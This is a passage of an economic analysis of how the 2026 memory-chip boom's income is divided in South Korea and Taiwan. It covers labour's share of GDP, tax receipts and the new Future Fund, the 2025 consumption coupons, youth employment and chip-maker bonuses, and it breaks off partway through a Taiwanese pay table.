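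IT companies account for 46% of equipment investment in manufacturing, so much of South Korea's investment now depends on the chip market. Lee Jae-ho, a BOK official, cited halted data-centre projects in the United States as a reason for caution. When the savings are invested, part of the money will pay for Dutch, Japanese and American machines.

### Labour's share of GDP

Labour's share is the part of GDP that goes to employees as pay and employers' social insurance contributions. It covers the whole economy and does not require drawing a trend. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 41.1%, the lowest since comparable quarterly figures began in 2010, according to *반도체 초호황의 역설…GDP에서 ‘노동 몫’ 역대 최저* (박 and 김, 2026).

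| Share of South Korea's GDP | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 47.9% | 41.1% |
| Operating surplus | 43.9% | 51.9% |

In the first half of 2026, pay was 7.9% higher than a year earlier, while operating surplus was 38.7% higher and nominal GDP 21.9% higher. Based on the shares in the table, employees received about 17 won of every extra 100 won of GDP, and owners about 78. The BOK's split of the excess is more lopsided, with 10% going to employees and 90% to owners, because it leaves out normal wage growth.

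The gap between the two shares is now 10.8 percentage points. It never exceeded 3 points during the memory boom of 2016–2018, so a chip boom does not always reduce labour's share this much. The gap is larger this time because prices have risen more.

These figures are not comparable with the BOK's annual labour share, which excludes the wear on machines and buildings. They also include the earnings of the self-employed, such as barbers, in operating surplus, the same category as Samsung's profit.

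Labour's share may recover in early 2027, when chip makers pay bonuses for 2026, but few people will receive them. Average pay at the memory makers was 140 million won in the first half of 2026, compared with 29 to 51 million won at 15 listed suppliers. In a separate report on consumption, the BOK concluded that bonuses and dividends mainly help high earners. Households on low and middle incomes depend more on government transfers and a stronger won.

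The household survey shows that earned income in the poorest fifth of households was 9.2% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier. The chip boom did not prevent this fall, though it may not have caused it.

### Why the BOK expected more spending in July

The BOK was more hopeful about household spending in a note of 19 July, *이번 교역조건 개선은 왜 다른가* ("Why this improvement in the terms of trade is different"). It compared the current gain with three earlier ones:

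| Period | Main reason the terms of trade improved |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Imports became cheaper in the global financial crisis |
| 2015–2016 | American shale production made oil cheaper |
| 2020 | Imports became cheaper in the pandemic |
| 2026 | Chip exports became more expensive, despite a rise in oil prices |

According to Choi, the BOK found that households treated gains from cheap imports as temporary and saved more of them. The bank argued that when export prices rise, by contrast, exporters sell more and raise pay, and workers spend the extra income because they expect it to last. Exporters also invest sooner because they need more capacity to meet demand. Large bonus announcements had already pushed wage growth well above its pace in the earlier periods.

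Imports often become cheaper when the world economy is in trouble, and people then have other reasons to save. In 2009 they feared for their jobs, and in 2020 many shops and restaurants were closed. Unless the BOK's estimates fully allow for this, they understate households' willingness to spend the gains from cheaper imports.

A terms-of-trade gain from expensive chips goes first to chip companies, whereas one from cheap oil helps anyone who drives or heats a home. In July 2026, when the terms of trade improved by a record amount, import prices were still nearly 20% higher than a year earlier, according to asiae.co.kr's *Import Prices Fall for Second Month* (2026). So households were paying more for imports while the country as a whole was getting richer. KDI listed expensive oil among the reasons consumption grew slowly in the third quarter, and saw no clear sign yet that chip income was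 spreading across households.

### Where the two notes pull apart

In July the Bank of Korea expected people to spend their higher income because they would see it as lasting. In November it described bonuses as closer to one-off income, which households spend a smaller share of.

The July and November statements can both be true, because July's compared chip money with gains from cheap imports and November's compared it with an ordinary pay rise. Suppose households spend 10 won of every 100 won they gain from cheap oil, 20 won of every 100 from a chip bonus and 40 won of every 100 from a permanent raise. Each won of chip money would then lead to more spending than a won gained from cheap oil, but less than a won from a permanent raise.

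The more serious difference is about how much money reaches households at all. July's argument runs through wages, but November's figures give employees only a tenth of the excess. Consumption depends on the share of the money that households receive multiplied by the share they spend. The BOK estimated in August that the share of bonus spent was 27% in 2025 and 21% in 2026, as 홍 (2026), in *삼전닉스 성과급이 소비 살렸다…올해까지 1.7조 효과*, reported. The first row below uses the 2026 figure, and the other two change one number each:

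| Share households receive | Share they spend | Consumption per 100 won of excess |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 21% | 1.5 won |
| 7% | 50% | 3.5 won |
| 30% | 21% | 6.3 won |

Based on the first row, all 576 trillion won would raise consumption by about 9 trillion won. That is less than 1% of South Korean households' annual spending, which makes KDI's estimate of a near-zero effect in 2026 more plausible. Even if households spent half of their share, consumption would rise by less than 2%.

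The notes also differ on investment. In July the BOK expected exporters to expand at once, but in November it found that companies would save four times as much as they invested this year. The difference may only be a matter of timing, since a chip plant takes years to build.

### Taiwan and its foreign shareholders

TSMC's 2025 results provide a rough Taiwanese comparison for the later steps of the BOK's split. The company made a net profit of about NT$1.72 trillion and paid dividends of NT$18 a share during the year. Foreign investors owned a little over 70% of its shares.

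| TSMC's 2025 profit | NT$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by the company | 1,250 | 73% |
| Dividends to foreign shareholders | 330 | 19% |
| Dividends to shareholders in Taiwan | 140 | 8% |

These are shares of profit after pay and tax, so they are not directly comparable with the BOK's. But the pattern is similar, with the company keeping most of the money. The big difference is that TSMC spent about $41 billion on plants and equipment in 2025, roughly as much as the profit it kept, although some of the spending went to plants abroad and much of it to imported machines.

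Taiwan's real gross national income, which subtracts dividends paid abroad, grew slightly faster than its real GDP in 2025, so payments to foreigners did not cancel the gain for Taiwan as a whole.

That comparison makes Taiwan look better than it should, however, because statisticians generally subtract foreign portfolio investors' share of profits from national income only when companies pay it out as dividends. The NT$1.25 trillion that TSMC kept therefore counts as Taiwanese income, even though foreigners own most of the company.

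The same applies to South Korea, where foreign investors have long held around half of Samsung and SK hynix. If foreigners own half of the companies that are saving the 266 trillion won, they have a claim on 133 trillion of it, but the BOK's split attributes only 30 trillion to foreigners and financial institutions together. Foreign ownership matters a great deal if the companies pay the money out, but less if they use it to build plants in South Korea, because local builders earn the same whoever owns the shares.

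Taiwan's boom has come more from extra output than from higher prices, so labour's share of income should have fallen less there than in South Korea. Labour's share can still fall if output grows much faster than employment and wages. Household saving is hard to separate from company saving in the national totals. Consumption grew far less than national income in 2025, but companies did a large part of the saving, as TSMC's retained profit alone shows.

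The richest fifth of Taiwanese households had 6.14 times the disposable income of the poorest fifth in 2024, up from 6.12 times in 2023, according to DGBAS, so the gap hardly changed in the early part of the AI boom. These figures predate the growth of 2025 and 2026, and household surveys tend to miss some of the dividends and profits from shares that go to the rich.

### What a one-year split leaves out

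The 7% is only what households receive in 2026, and their eventual gain could be much larger. If Samsung uses 100 won of its savings to pay a South Korean builder in 2028, part of it becomes bricklayers' wages, which the 2026 accounts will not include. Government spending can likewise turn part of the 31% into household income. Like the national accounts, the split also does not compare 2026 with what the year would have been like without the boom.

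Gains on shares are also missing, because national accounts do not treat them as income. They seem to have little effect on spending in South Korea. The BOK estimated in May that households spend 130 won more for every 10,000 won their shares gain, as reported in asiae.co.kr's *Households Spend Only 130 Won for Every 10,000 Won Earned*. In the United States and Europe the figure is 300 to 400 won. South Korean households hold few shares relative to their income, the rich own most of them, and people regard the gains as temporary. By the same estimate, a 100 trillion won loss on shares would cut consumption by 1.3 trillion won.

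The boom has also led to higher interest rates, a cost that the income split does not include. *Soaring borrowing costs deepen gap between Korea's chip-led growth, household finances* (Park, 2026) reports that the Bank of Korea cited stronger growth from chip exports when it raised its rate in November. Average household interest payments had already reached a record in the third quarter, Xinhua reported. The bank also warned in September that the new income could flow into housing, which would make a first home more expensive for people whose pay has not risen.

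## Budget records: tax revenue and how governments used it

Most of the chip money that leaves South Korean companies goes to the government. The BOK estimates that the government receives 31% of the excess and households receive 7%. Families with no chip workers and no shares can still gain if the government spends that money on them. Budget records show how much the government has received so far and how it has used the money.

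### How chip profits become tax revenue

Governments collect revenue from AI-driven growth through several taxes. Companies pay corporate tax on their profits, at a top rate of 25% in South Korea since January 2026. Workers pay income tax on bonuses, and shareholders pay it on dividends. The state also takes a small percentage of every share sale. Chip exports bring in no value-added tax, because South Korea, like most countries, does not charge it on exports.

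Xinhua's *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September* (2026) gives the rise in each tax over the first nine months of 2026:

| South Korea, January–September 2026 | Rise on a year earlier, trillion won | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax | 51.9 | 54% |
| Income tax | 15.7 | 16% |
| Special rural tax, mostly from share trading | 10.3 | 11% |
| Securities transaction tax | 7.5 | 8% |
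| Other taxes | 10.0 | 10% |
| Total | 95.4 | |

Combined revenue from the two taxes on share trading rose by more than income tax revenue. It will probably be the first to fall, because brokers send these taxes to the government within weeks and share prices have fallen since the summer. Some of the income tax came from property sales, which have little to do with chips.

Corporate tax arrives much later than the profits. A company whose financial year ends in December files its return the following March. Members of large business groups also close provisional accounts for the first half, file at the end of August and pay by the end of September of the same year, according to 이 (2026), in *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?*. By July, corporate tax receipts were only 4.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier. The other 47.5 trillion won of the rise came in August and September.

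The same calendar pushes much of the tax on 2026 profits into 2027. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix made operating profits of 244.9 trillion won in the first half, and the finance ministry expects 638 trillion for the year, up from 91 trillion in 2025:

| Joint profit of Samsung and SK hynix | Trillion won | Tax due | Tax at 25%, before credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 245 | August–September 2026 | 61 |
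| Second half of 2026 (forecast) | 393 | from March 2027 | 98 |

These are upper limits, since both companies earn some profit abroad and can claim tax credits. Large companies may deduct from their tax 20% of what they spend on chip plants and equipment, and a higher share of some research spending. Under a minimum tax, a large company still pays at least 17% of its taxable income, so credits can cut its bill by about a third at most. Credits matter less in a boom driven by prices, because profits rise much faster than spending on new plants. But companies can carry unused credits forward, and both chip makers lost money in 2023, so they may be using up old credits now.

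Taiwan collects tax later still. Companies there pay 20% tax on their profits and file in May for the previous year. In September they normally pay an instalment equal to half of the previous year's bill, so the extra tax from a sudden jump in profits may not reach the treasury until the following May. Taiwan also charges 5% on profits that companies keep instead of paying out, and collects it a year after the main tax. If TSMC kept profits it earned in 2026, it would pay the last tax on them in May 2028.

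### South Korea's receipts against the budget, 2021–2027

The finance ministry's figures, in trillions of won, show that it has both overestimated and underestimated revenue by wide margins. The 2026 and 2027 rows are forecasts.

| Year | Original budget | Receipts | Gap | Of which corporate tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 282.7 | 344.1 | +61.4 | 70.4 |
| 2022 | 343.4 | 395.9 | +52.5 | 103.6 |
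| 2023 | 400.5 | 344.1 | −56.4 | 80.4 |
| 2024 | 367.3 | 336.5 | −30.8 | 62.5 |
| 2025 | 382.4 | 373.9 | −8.5 | 84.6 |
| 2026 | 390.2 | 478.6 | +88.4 | 136.4 |
| 2027 | about 584 | | | 216.7 |

The ministry has already raised its 2026 forecast twice. An extra budget in April added 25.2 trillion won, according to *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (Jun, 2026), and a new estimate in September added 63.2 trillion won. The 2027 corporate tax forecast comes from *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (Park, 2026). *내년 세수 37%가 법인세…의존도 높아 세수 전망도 '출렁'* (임, 2026) puts corporate tax at 37.1% of all national tax that year, which implies the total of about 584 trillion won.

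The two chip makers account for a large part of the expected rise in receipts. In *Semiconductor boom puts Korea on track for record high tax revenue*, Jun (2026) estimated in August that their earnings would bring in more than $35 billion in extra tax revenue. If all of it arrives this year, it would make up about 45% of the rise. The tax on their second-half profits alone could make up as much as 45% of the corporate tax forecast for 2027.

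A BOK researcher quoted by Choi said that the IT boom of 2021–2022 brought a surge in tax revenue, which quickly turned into a shortfall when the industry slowed. A boom in property and shares had also raised receipts in 2021. The government based its 2023 budget on 2022's high figures and collected 14% less than planned. Samsung's domestic business lost money in 2023, so the company paid no corporate tax on that year's results.

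The government chose to cover the revenue shortfall by drawing on a fund it keeps for managing the exchange rate and by sending less money to local governments and schools, rather than by issuing extra bonds. The slump in memory prices therefore affected schools even in towns with no chip plant, which shows that the public budget can spread a downturn at least as widely as a boom.

### Where the extra money went in 2026

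In the first nine months of 2026, the government's total revenue, including social security contributions and other income, was 124.6 trillion won higher than a year earlier. Spending rose by 40.7 trillion won, about a third of the extra revenue, and the rest reduced the deficit. Excluding the social security funds, the deficit was 32.0 trillion won, 70.5 trillion won smaller than a year earlier.

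The April extra budget paid for measures to cushion the war in the Middle East. Spending the additional 63.2 trillion won is harder, because the government needs another extra budget to use revenue above its forecast. 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, gives the plan for the 56.2 trillion of it that comes from domestic taxes:

- 5 trillion won reduces bond sales.
- 10.8 trillion goes to local governments, which receive a fixed 19.24% of domestic taxes by law.
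- Up to 40.4 trillion goes to a new fund, after the government has covered gaps in other accounts.

At an interest rate of 4%, cutting debt by 5 trillion won saves taxpayers only 0.2 trillion won a year for as long as the debt would have lasted. The money for local governments is a better way to reach the rest of the economy, since most of it pays for staff, services and construction within the country. However, it is also the least reliable route, as local governments experienced in 2023.

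### The Future Fund

Parliament passed the law creating the Future Fund (미래대응기금) on the night of 2 December 2026, together with a 2027 budget of 825 trillion won, 13.3% more than the original 2026 budget. The Fund starts operating in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won.

The Fund's main income is the part of domestic tax revenue above the trend of the past ten years, which the government puts at 158.5 trillion won for 2027. The government calls this revenue "additional" rather than "excess". Excess revenue is whatever exceeds the budget forecast, and spending it takes an extra budget. The government can plan for additional revenue in advance and put it into the Fund through the ordinary budget, as 이희경 (2026) explained in *‘초과→추가세수’ 용어 변경 왜*.

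| Future Fund, 2027 | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Growth industries | 13.7 |
| Regions outside the capital | 9.8 |
| Education and talent | 9.0 |
| Young people | 6.4 |
| **Total for programmes** | **39.0** |
| **Reserve** | **129.2** |

Other money from the Fund replaces borrowing or adds to the main budget. For example, parliament used 4.1 trillion won from it for additions such as childcare fees, job support and school meals for young children. Less than a fifth of the Fund goes to its own programmes in 2027, and nearly two-thirds stays in reserve.

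The governing Democratic Party defended the Fund as a reserve that would pay for long-term investment and steady the budget when revenue falls. The main opposition, the People Power Party, called it a way to get around parliament, according to 신 (2026), in *미래대응기금 두고 여야 충돌…“재정 안정화 저수지” vs “편법 저수지”*. The party wanted to repay debt first and objected that local governments would lose money.

In the final deal, parliament let the government change up to 20% of each main spending item without a vote, down from the 30% the government had wanted. The law also allows the Fund to repay government bonds with spare money. The opposition obtained a further 5 trillion won cut in bond sales and says it restored 10 trillion won of grants to local governments. The smaller Rebuilding Korea Party complained that the leaders of the two big parties had settled the matter behind closed doors (조, 2026, *2년 연속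 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*).

The critics have a point about control. Ministers can still move a fifth of the 39 trillion won, or 7.8 trillion, on their own. Ministries also got at least what they had requested for 125 of the 131 pure spending programmes in the original proposal. Programme spending fell from 45.4 trillion won in the proposal to 39.0 trillion, but the saving is smaller than it looks because the fall came mainly from moving 11 programmes worth 6.9 trillion to other accounts.

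According to 박 (2026), in *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충*, some economists also object that the government is borrowing in order to save, while others find the compromise reasonable. If the state pays 4% on its bonds and earns 3% on the reserve, for example, holding 129.2 trillion won costs about 1.3 trillion won a year. That may be worth paying to avoid cutting school budgets in a slump, but only if the reserve is still available then.

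The government also expects public debt to fall from 51.6% of GDP in 2026 to 48.3% in 2027 (김 (2026), in *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*). It still plans a small deficit, so the ratio would fall mainly because nominal GDP is growing.

### Who gains from the Fund's spending

The Fund's largest account, for growth industries, may do the least for people outside the technology sector in its first years. The 2027 budget as a whole sets aside 2.6 trillion won for the chip industry and another 4.7 trillion for AI models, data, training and 10,000 graphics processors to run AI. South Korea imports those processors, so some of the tax on memory chips will pay for foreign chips. Grants for regions and education should keep more money in the country, because much of that money goes to wages and construction.

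임 and 이 (2026) calculated in *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다* that the first version of the Fund also had more than 7 trillion won of cash and direct support for households. This included a child allowance, a basic income for farming and fishing areas, and a savings scheme for young people. The child allowance has since moved to the main budget. The savings scheme pays people to put money aside, so it will add little to shops' sales until the accounts mature.

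Counting all of this as spillover would overstate the chip boom's effect, because the government might have introduced the child allowance anyway and borrowed the money. In that case, the boom only changed how the allowance was funded. *Global banks split on Korea's 2027 growth outlook* (Lee, 2026) reports that Nomura, a Japanese bank, expects the Fund to lift growth only modestly in 2027.

### How long the reserve would last

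Parliament's Budget Office expects domestic tax revenue to exceed its trend in 2027 and 2028, but not in 2029 or 2030. Without new income, a reserve of 129.2 trillion won could fund programmes costing 39 trillion won a year for a little over three years.

But the reserve also covers shortfalls in the main budget. Those of 2023 and 2024 totalled 87.2 trillion won. Covering the same amount again would leave 42 trillion won in the reserve, enough for about one year of programmes. The next shortfall could easily be larger because the budget now depends more on chip profits. Corporate tax revenue fell by 40% from 2022 to 2024, and the same percentage fall from the 2027 forecast would reduce revenue by 86 trillion won a year.

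If the government recalculates the trend line every year, the very high receipts of 2026–2028 will raise it, and less revenue will count as above trend even if chip profits stay high. That would cut off the Fund's income before the boom ended, but childcare fees and youth programmes need money every year. Corden saw this danger in the Dutch gas money.

### What cash payments do: the 2025 coupons

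The best evidence on giving money to households comes from the consumption coupons of 2025. The chip boom did not fund them, since the government paid for them largely by borrowing in a year of weak receipts. But they still show what would happen if it distributed a windfall the same way.

South Korea's government gave out 13.5 trillion won in two rounds. Everyone received at least 150,000 won (about $110) from July, and the poorer 90% received another 100,000 won from September. People had to spend the money by 30 November, in their home area and mostly at businesses with sales of no more than 3 billion won a year. About 70% of it went onto credit and debit cards.

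*민생회복 소비쿠폰의 경제적 효과 평가* (하, 류, 양 and colleagues, 2026), a BOK study from June, measured the coupons' effect in two ways. The first used monthly sales data from six card companies with 78% of the market. It matched businesses that could take coupons with similar ones that could not, by industry, location and age, and compared how their sales changed. Sales rose by 2.91% more at the businesses that took coupons. Nationwide, that came to 2.8 trillion won, or 31% of the coupon money on cards. Other methods gave estimates from 16% to 40%.

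This comparison can overstate the gain. If a family buys 10,000 won of groceries at a corner shop instead of a larger one, total spending doesn't change, but the gap between the two shops' sales grows by 20,000 won. Some spending probably shifted this way, because sales fell at businesses that were in eligible industries but too large to take coupons.

The second method avoids that problem but relies on people's honesty and memory. The researchers asked coupon users which purchases they would have made anyway. They surveyed 1,536 people in August and 1,010 in the autumn, 909 of whom had also answered in August. Based on their answers, about 20% of the coupon money went to purchases they would not otherwise have made. The share was 25% among the poorest fifth and 17% among the richest. Some of these purchases may only have been made earlier than planned.

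The study estimates the total effect at 0.12% of GDP in 2025. This excludes what shopkeepers did with their extra income, so the full effect could be larger. The effect on sales was gone two months after the first round of coupons and one month after the second. Sales at businesses that accepted the coupons rose most outside the Seoul region, by 6.37%.

The 20% is close to the BOK's estimate that chip workers spend 21% of their 2026 bonuses. The methods differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that moving money from chip workers to the whole population would change who benefits much more than it would change total spending. Paying only poorer households would raise the total a little. If the government had given away all 40.4 trillion won that it may add to the Fund from this year's receipts, and people had spent 20% of it, spending would have risen by about 8 trillion won,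 mostly within a few months.

### Taiwan's surpluses

Taiwan has debated the same choices for longer. Its 2024 tax receipts across all levels of government were a record NT$528.3 billion above budget. A large surplus in 2022 had already funded a NT$6,000 cash payment to every resident in 2023.

In 2025 Taiwan's cabinet proposed a special package of NT$410 billion to help the country cope with American tariffs and military threats. It included NT$150 billion for defence and security, NT$100 billion for the state power company, support for exporters, and money for the labour and health insurance funds. In July the two opposition parties, which together control the legislature, removed the power company's money and added about NT$235 billion to pay each resident NT$10,000. These changes raised the total to NT$545 billion.

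The opposition argued that the government had collected too much tax and should return the excess. The cabinet replied that the constitution does not let legislators add spending, and that the government should not borrow to hand out cash when it was already in debt. The cabinet conceded in August, and the payments began in November.

If Taiwanese residents spent 20% of the money on things they would not otherwise have bought, as South Koreans did, the payments added about NT$47 billion to consumption, or 0.4% of a year's total. The true figure could be lower, because the payments were in cash with no spending deadline. The payments will also make consumption in the last quarter of 2026 look weaker than it is, because it will be compared with the quarter in which they began.

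The rest of the package works more slowly. Money for the insurance funds helps pay future pensions and medical bills but hardly changes spending now. Defence money stays in Taiwan when it pays for soldiers, shelters or locally made drones, but much of Taiwan's military equipment comes from the United States. Taiwan can also keep some of the gains from the boom by taxing dividends paid to foreign shareholders at up to 21%, which would be as much as NT$69 billion on TSMC's 2025 payments.

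## Labour statistics: jobs and pay inside and outside chip firms

Most households live on wages, so a boom that reaches them should raise employment or pay. Taiwan and South Korea publish figures on both every month, which makes labour statistics the most up-to-date evidence on people outside the chip industry.

### How many people make chips

IT manufacturing employs 2.6% of South Korea's workers, Choi reported, or about 760,000 of 29.2 million. Chip makers employ only some of them, with 5% of manufacturing workers in 2024, or about 200,000 people if manufacturing employs around 4 million. Taiwan's chip industry employs about 300,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *Outside TSMC, ordinary Taiwanese remain detached from its bonuses, Taiwan's 10% growth* (2026). That is also roughly 2.6% of Taiwan's workers, and the figure excludes many of the people who build servers.

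*AI 시대 반도체 고용 7% 뛰었는데…청년 일자리는 5.5만명 줄었다* (이, 2026) reports that South Korea's employment insurance scheme had 7% more members in the chip industry in September 2026 than a year earlier. On a base of 200,000 workers, that is about 14,000 jobs. The separate household survey found 16,000 more manufacturing jobs that month, the first rise in 27 months, so the chip industry may account for most of the increase.

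The government credited strong exports for the September rise. A month later, manufacturing employment was 7,000 lower than a year earlier, although chip exports had grown by 259.4%. 김 reported the statistics agency's explanation that chip plants need a lot of machinery and few people.

Chip makers' hiring may pick up. The Bank of Korea found that during the memory boom of the 2010s, hiring picked up after a delay, and it cited a forecast that chip jobs would grow by 5.1% in the second half of 2026. But even if chip makers doubled their staff, South Korea's total employment would rise by only about 0.7%, so large job gains would have to come from other industries.

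### Where South Korea's new jobs are

The changes below are in thousands of workers. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from KDI, and those for the year to October 2026 come from 김 (2026), *취업자 4개월 연속 10만명대 증가…청년 취업자 48개월째·40대 8개월째 감소*.

| South Korea, change in workers (thousands) | 2023 to 2025 | October 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −79 | −7 |
| Construction | −174 | −42 |
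| All services | +731 | +272 |
| Health and social care | +320 | +249 |
| Hotels and restaurants | +22 | −137 |
| Wholesale and retail | −62 | 0 |
| Whole economy | +352 | +139 |

In the year to October, health care and public administration together gained 274,000 workers, while the rest of the economy lost 135,000. The finance ministry attributed the gains to rising demand for care and to government job schemes. Tax on chip profits could pay for more such jobs from 2027, but care work already added 143,000 jobs in 2023, before the boom.

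The fall in hotel and restaurant employment is the strongest evidence against a spillover, because these are among the first places where people spend extra income. Employment there was still growing slightly from April to July 2026. It then fell sharply, and the October drop was the largest since February 2021, according to 金融界's *韩国10月15至29岁就业人数同比减少19.6万人，连续48个月下降* (2026). The consumption coupons probably made that drop look larger by raising employment in October 2025, but only a little, since hotels and restaurants had just 22,000 more workers that month than a year before.

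These counts can't measure the boom's effect on jobs, because the survey records a worker's industry, not who pays for the work. A welder building a Samsung plant counts as a construction worker, and a contractor's cleaner inside the plant may count under business services. A waiter who serves chip engineers is counted the same way as a waiter in a town without a plant. The boom may therefore have created jobs in industries that shrank overall, and restaurants might have lost more than 137,000 workers without it. Small changes in a sample survey also mean little, including the 16,000 manufacturing jobs that the government celebrated in September.

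### Why fewer young South Koreans are working

In October 2026 the number of South Koreans aged 15 to 29 in work fell for the 48th month in a row, to 196,000 fewer than a year earlier. The only longer run of declines lasted 62 months, from 2004 to 2009. The share of young people in work was 42.9%, the lowest for any October in six years, according to 이 (2026), *취업자 넉달째 10만명대↑…청년 고용률은 30개월째↓ 6년래 최저(종합2보)*.

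The number began falling in November 2022, when memory makers were in a slump. The present boom therefore didn't cause the fall, but it hasn't stopped it.

South Korea's shrinking youth population explains part of the fall. The age group shrank by 141,000 over the year to October. At the previous year's employment rate of 44.6%, that alone would have removed about 63,000 workers. The other 133,000, or two-thirds of the fall, came from a smaller share of young people working. That share has fallen every month only since May 2024, so the early part of the 48-month run was probably due more to the shrinking population.

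The trouble is concentrated among people in their early twenties:

| Age group, October 2026 | Change in workers | Share in work | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | −120,000 | 40.0% | −3.6 points |
| 25–29 | −84,000 | 71.0% | −0.5 points |

There are perhaps 3.5 million people aged 25 to 29, so a half-point drop in their employment rate is fewer than 20,000 jobs. Most of the fall in the number employed in this group is because the group itself is shrinking. Many people aged 20 to 24 are students with part-time jobs, often in cafés and restaurants. Temporary jobs across the economy fell by 107,000 over the same year, while permanent ones rose by 287,000. The finance ministry also named restaurants as a cause in November.

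In June the ministry had given other reasons, including changes in industry, the war in the Middle East and employers hiring experienced people as posts open instead of recruiting graduates in batches. The preference for experienced people is consistent with the rise of 128,000 in workers in their thirties, though a large generation born in the early 1990s has also reached that age.

Construction explains less of the fall in the number of young workers. Builders employed 42,000 fewer people of all ages in October, and even if every lost job had belonged to someone under 30, that would account for about a fifth of the fall.

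Some employers may also be using AI for work they used to give to new graduates. If this were widespread, office jobs should be scarce and graduates in their late twenties should be suffering most. But the number of office workers rose by 207,000 in the year to October and the number of professionals by 194,000, so a large effect is unlikely so far. A smaller effect is still possible, because these counts combine all ages and firms could be keeping experienced staff while hiring fewer juniors.

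The low unemployment rate, 2.0% in October, makes the job market look better than it is. Economist Hyosung Kwon, quoted by 金融界, said it fell because people had left the labour market, not because hiring had improved. Youth unemployment fell slightly to 5.2%. A broader measure, which also counts people who want more hours or would take a job but aren't looking, rose to 15.1%.

### Taiwanese workers on reduced hours

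Taiwan's labour ministry regularly counts the workers whose employers have cut their hours because business is poor. Newspapers often call this unpaid leave. 李 (2026) explained in *11月減班休息人數大幅下降 近千名勞工恢復勞動條件* that the ministry rejects the name because employers must still pay full-time monthly staff at least the minimum wage of NT$29,500 (about $900). In industries chosen for support, the government also covers 70% of the lost pay.

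Apart from a dip in late 2025, the number of workers in Taiwan on reduced hours was above 3,000 from July 2025 until June 2026, when it fell to 2,898. It was 2,168 in mid-November and 2,620 on 1 December, according to 三立新聞網's *勞動部新宣布 11月減班休息人數* (2026). Some of the November dip may reflect a rule change rather than better business, because the labour ministry cut the number of supported industries from nine to three on 1 November, giving other firms less reason to report.

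The workers on unpaid leave are mostly in industries the chip boom has not reached. Of the 2,620 on leave in December, 1,678 made metal goods, machinery or electrical equipment, and 741 were in Taichung, more than in any other city, 鉅亨網 reported. In June, employers gave American tariffs as the reason for 2,428 of the 2,898 workers on leave, according to 卡優新聞網's *無薪假降破3千人大關 逾千人恢復正常工時* (2026).

The shorter weeks at Taichung's machine makers are some evidence against Dutch disease. If TSMC were drawing away so many workers that these firms ran short, they would be offering overtime. They could still be short of engineers while having too little work for machinists.

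However, 2,620 people is about one in 4,400 of Taiwan's workers, so the count is a poor guide to how traditional industry is doing. It leaves out workers whose firms have closed and those who have only lost overtime. Ian Chang, who runs a woodworking-machinery company in Taichung, said many firms there had gone out of business, according to *Silicon riches, salary struggles*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

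### How chip makers set their bonuses

Under a September 2025 agreement with its union, SK hynix pays 10% of each year's operating profit to its staff as a bonus. The agreement abolished the cap on the bonus, which had been ten months' base pay. Workers receive 80% of the bonus at once and the rest over the next two years.

Samsung's older profit-sharing scheme paid workers part of a division's profit above a target, up to half a year's salary each. After a dispute over how to divide the chip profits, chip staff have been offered far more than that limit. A Samsung spokesman said they could receive up to $430,000 each if the company's operating profit reached about $200 billion, The Star reported. That is almost 13 years of pay at South Korea's average wage.

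TSMC has no such formula for the total, which its board decides each year. The company's rules require only that at least 1% of profit go to employees. The board approved NT$206.14 billion for 2025, 46.6% more than for 2024 and about 12% of net profit. That averages about NT$2.4 million ($75,000) for each of roughly 85,000 employees, nearly five times what the median full-time Taiwanese worker earns in a year before bonuses. When the idea of an arrangement like Samsung's came up at a shareholder meeting, TSMC's chair, C. C. Wei, answered that bonuses had already risen over the past three years.

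Staff at suppliers and contractors are not entitled to any of this money. Samsung has for years paid a separate, much smaller incentive to contractors' staff inside its chip plants. Pay at listed suppliers was already far below pay at the memory makers in the first half of 2026, and the 2027 bonuses will widen the gap.

### The two estimates of bonuses for 2027

The BOK has published two very different totals for the bonuses that Samsung and SK hynix will pay in 2027. In August it used 21.9 trillion won, which 서울신문's *삼전닉스 성과급 22조, 내년 성장률 최대 0.09%P 높인다* (2026) rounded to 22 trillion. In October it gave a total of about 60 trillion won, as 홍 (2026) reported in *삼전닉스 성과급 60조⋯"100만원 늘때 소비 11만원 증가*.

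The October figure is the whole bonus before tax, close to 10% of the 638 trillion won that the finance ministry expects the two companies to earn in 2026. The August figure covers only what workers can receive in cash after tax. If about 110,000 people share 60 trillion won, they get an average of roughly 550 million won each. Income tax takes about 44% of a bonus that size when it comes on top of a normal salary.

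| Bonuses for 2027 | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Total before tax | 60 |
| Income tax at about 44% | −26 |
| Left after tax | 34 |
| Payable in cash (BOK, August) | 21.9 |
| Remainder | about 12 |

The remaining 12 trillion won would have to reach workers later or in another form, such as deferred instalments or company shares. The BOK may also have expected higher profits in October than in August, which would make the remainder smaller.

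The BOK estimated in August that chip workers spend 21% of their 2026 bonuses, but in October that they spend about 11%. The August figure is a share of bonuses after tax. With tax at 44%, it is equivalent to about 12% of bonuses before tax, close to the October estimate.

The 60 trillion won in bonuses is more than four times what the government gave the whole population in coupons in 2025, and it goes to about 0.4% of the country's workers. Even within that group, individual amounts are uncertain. One Samsung employee told The Korea Times' *Million-dollar bonuses, shuttered shops* (2026) about buying a home on the strength of a 700 million won bonus, but that figure was what colleagues expected, not a confirmed payment.

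### Pay for everyone else

Average pay rises when a few people receive much more, so the median, the pay of the worker in the middle, is a better guide to a typical employee. Taiwan publishes both. These figures, from Newtalk新聞's *受僱員工前9月月薪成長2.93% 創26年同期次高* (2026), cover full-time Taiwanese employees from January to September 2026:

| Monthly pay in Taiwan | NT$ | Rise on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
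| Median, without bonuses or overtime | 41,120 | 3.36% |
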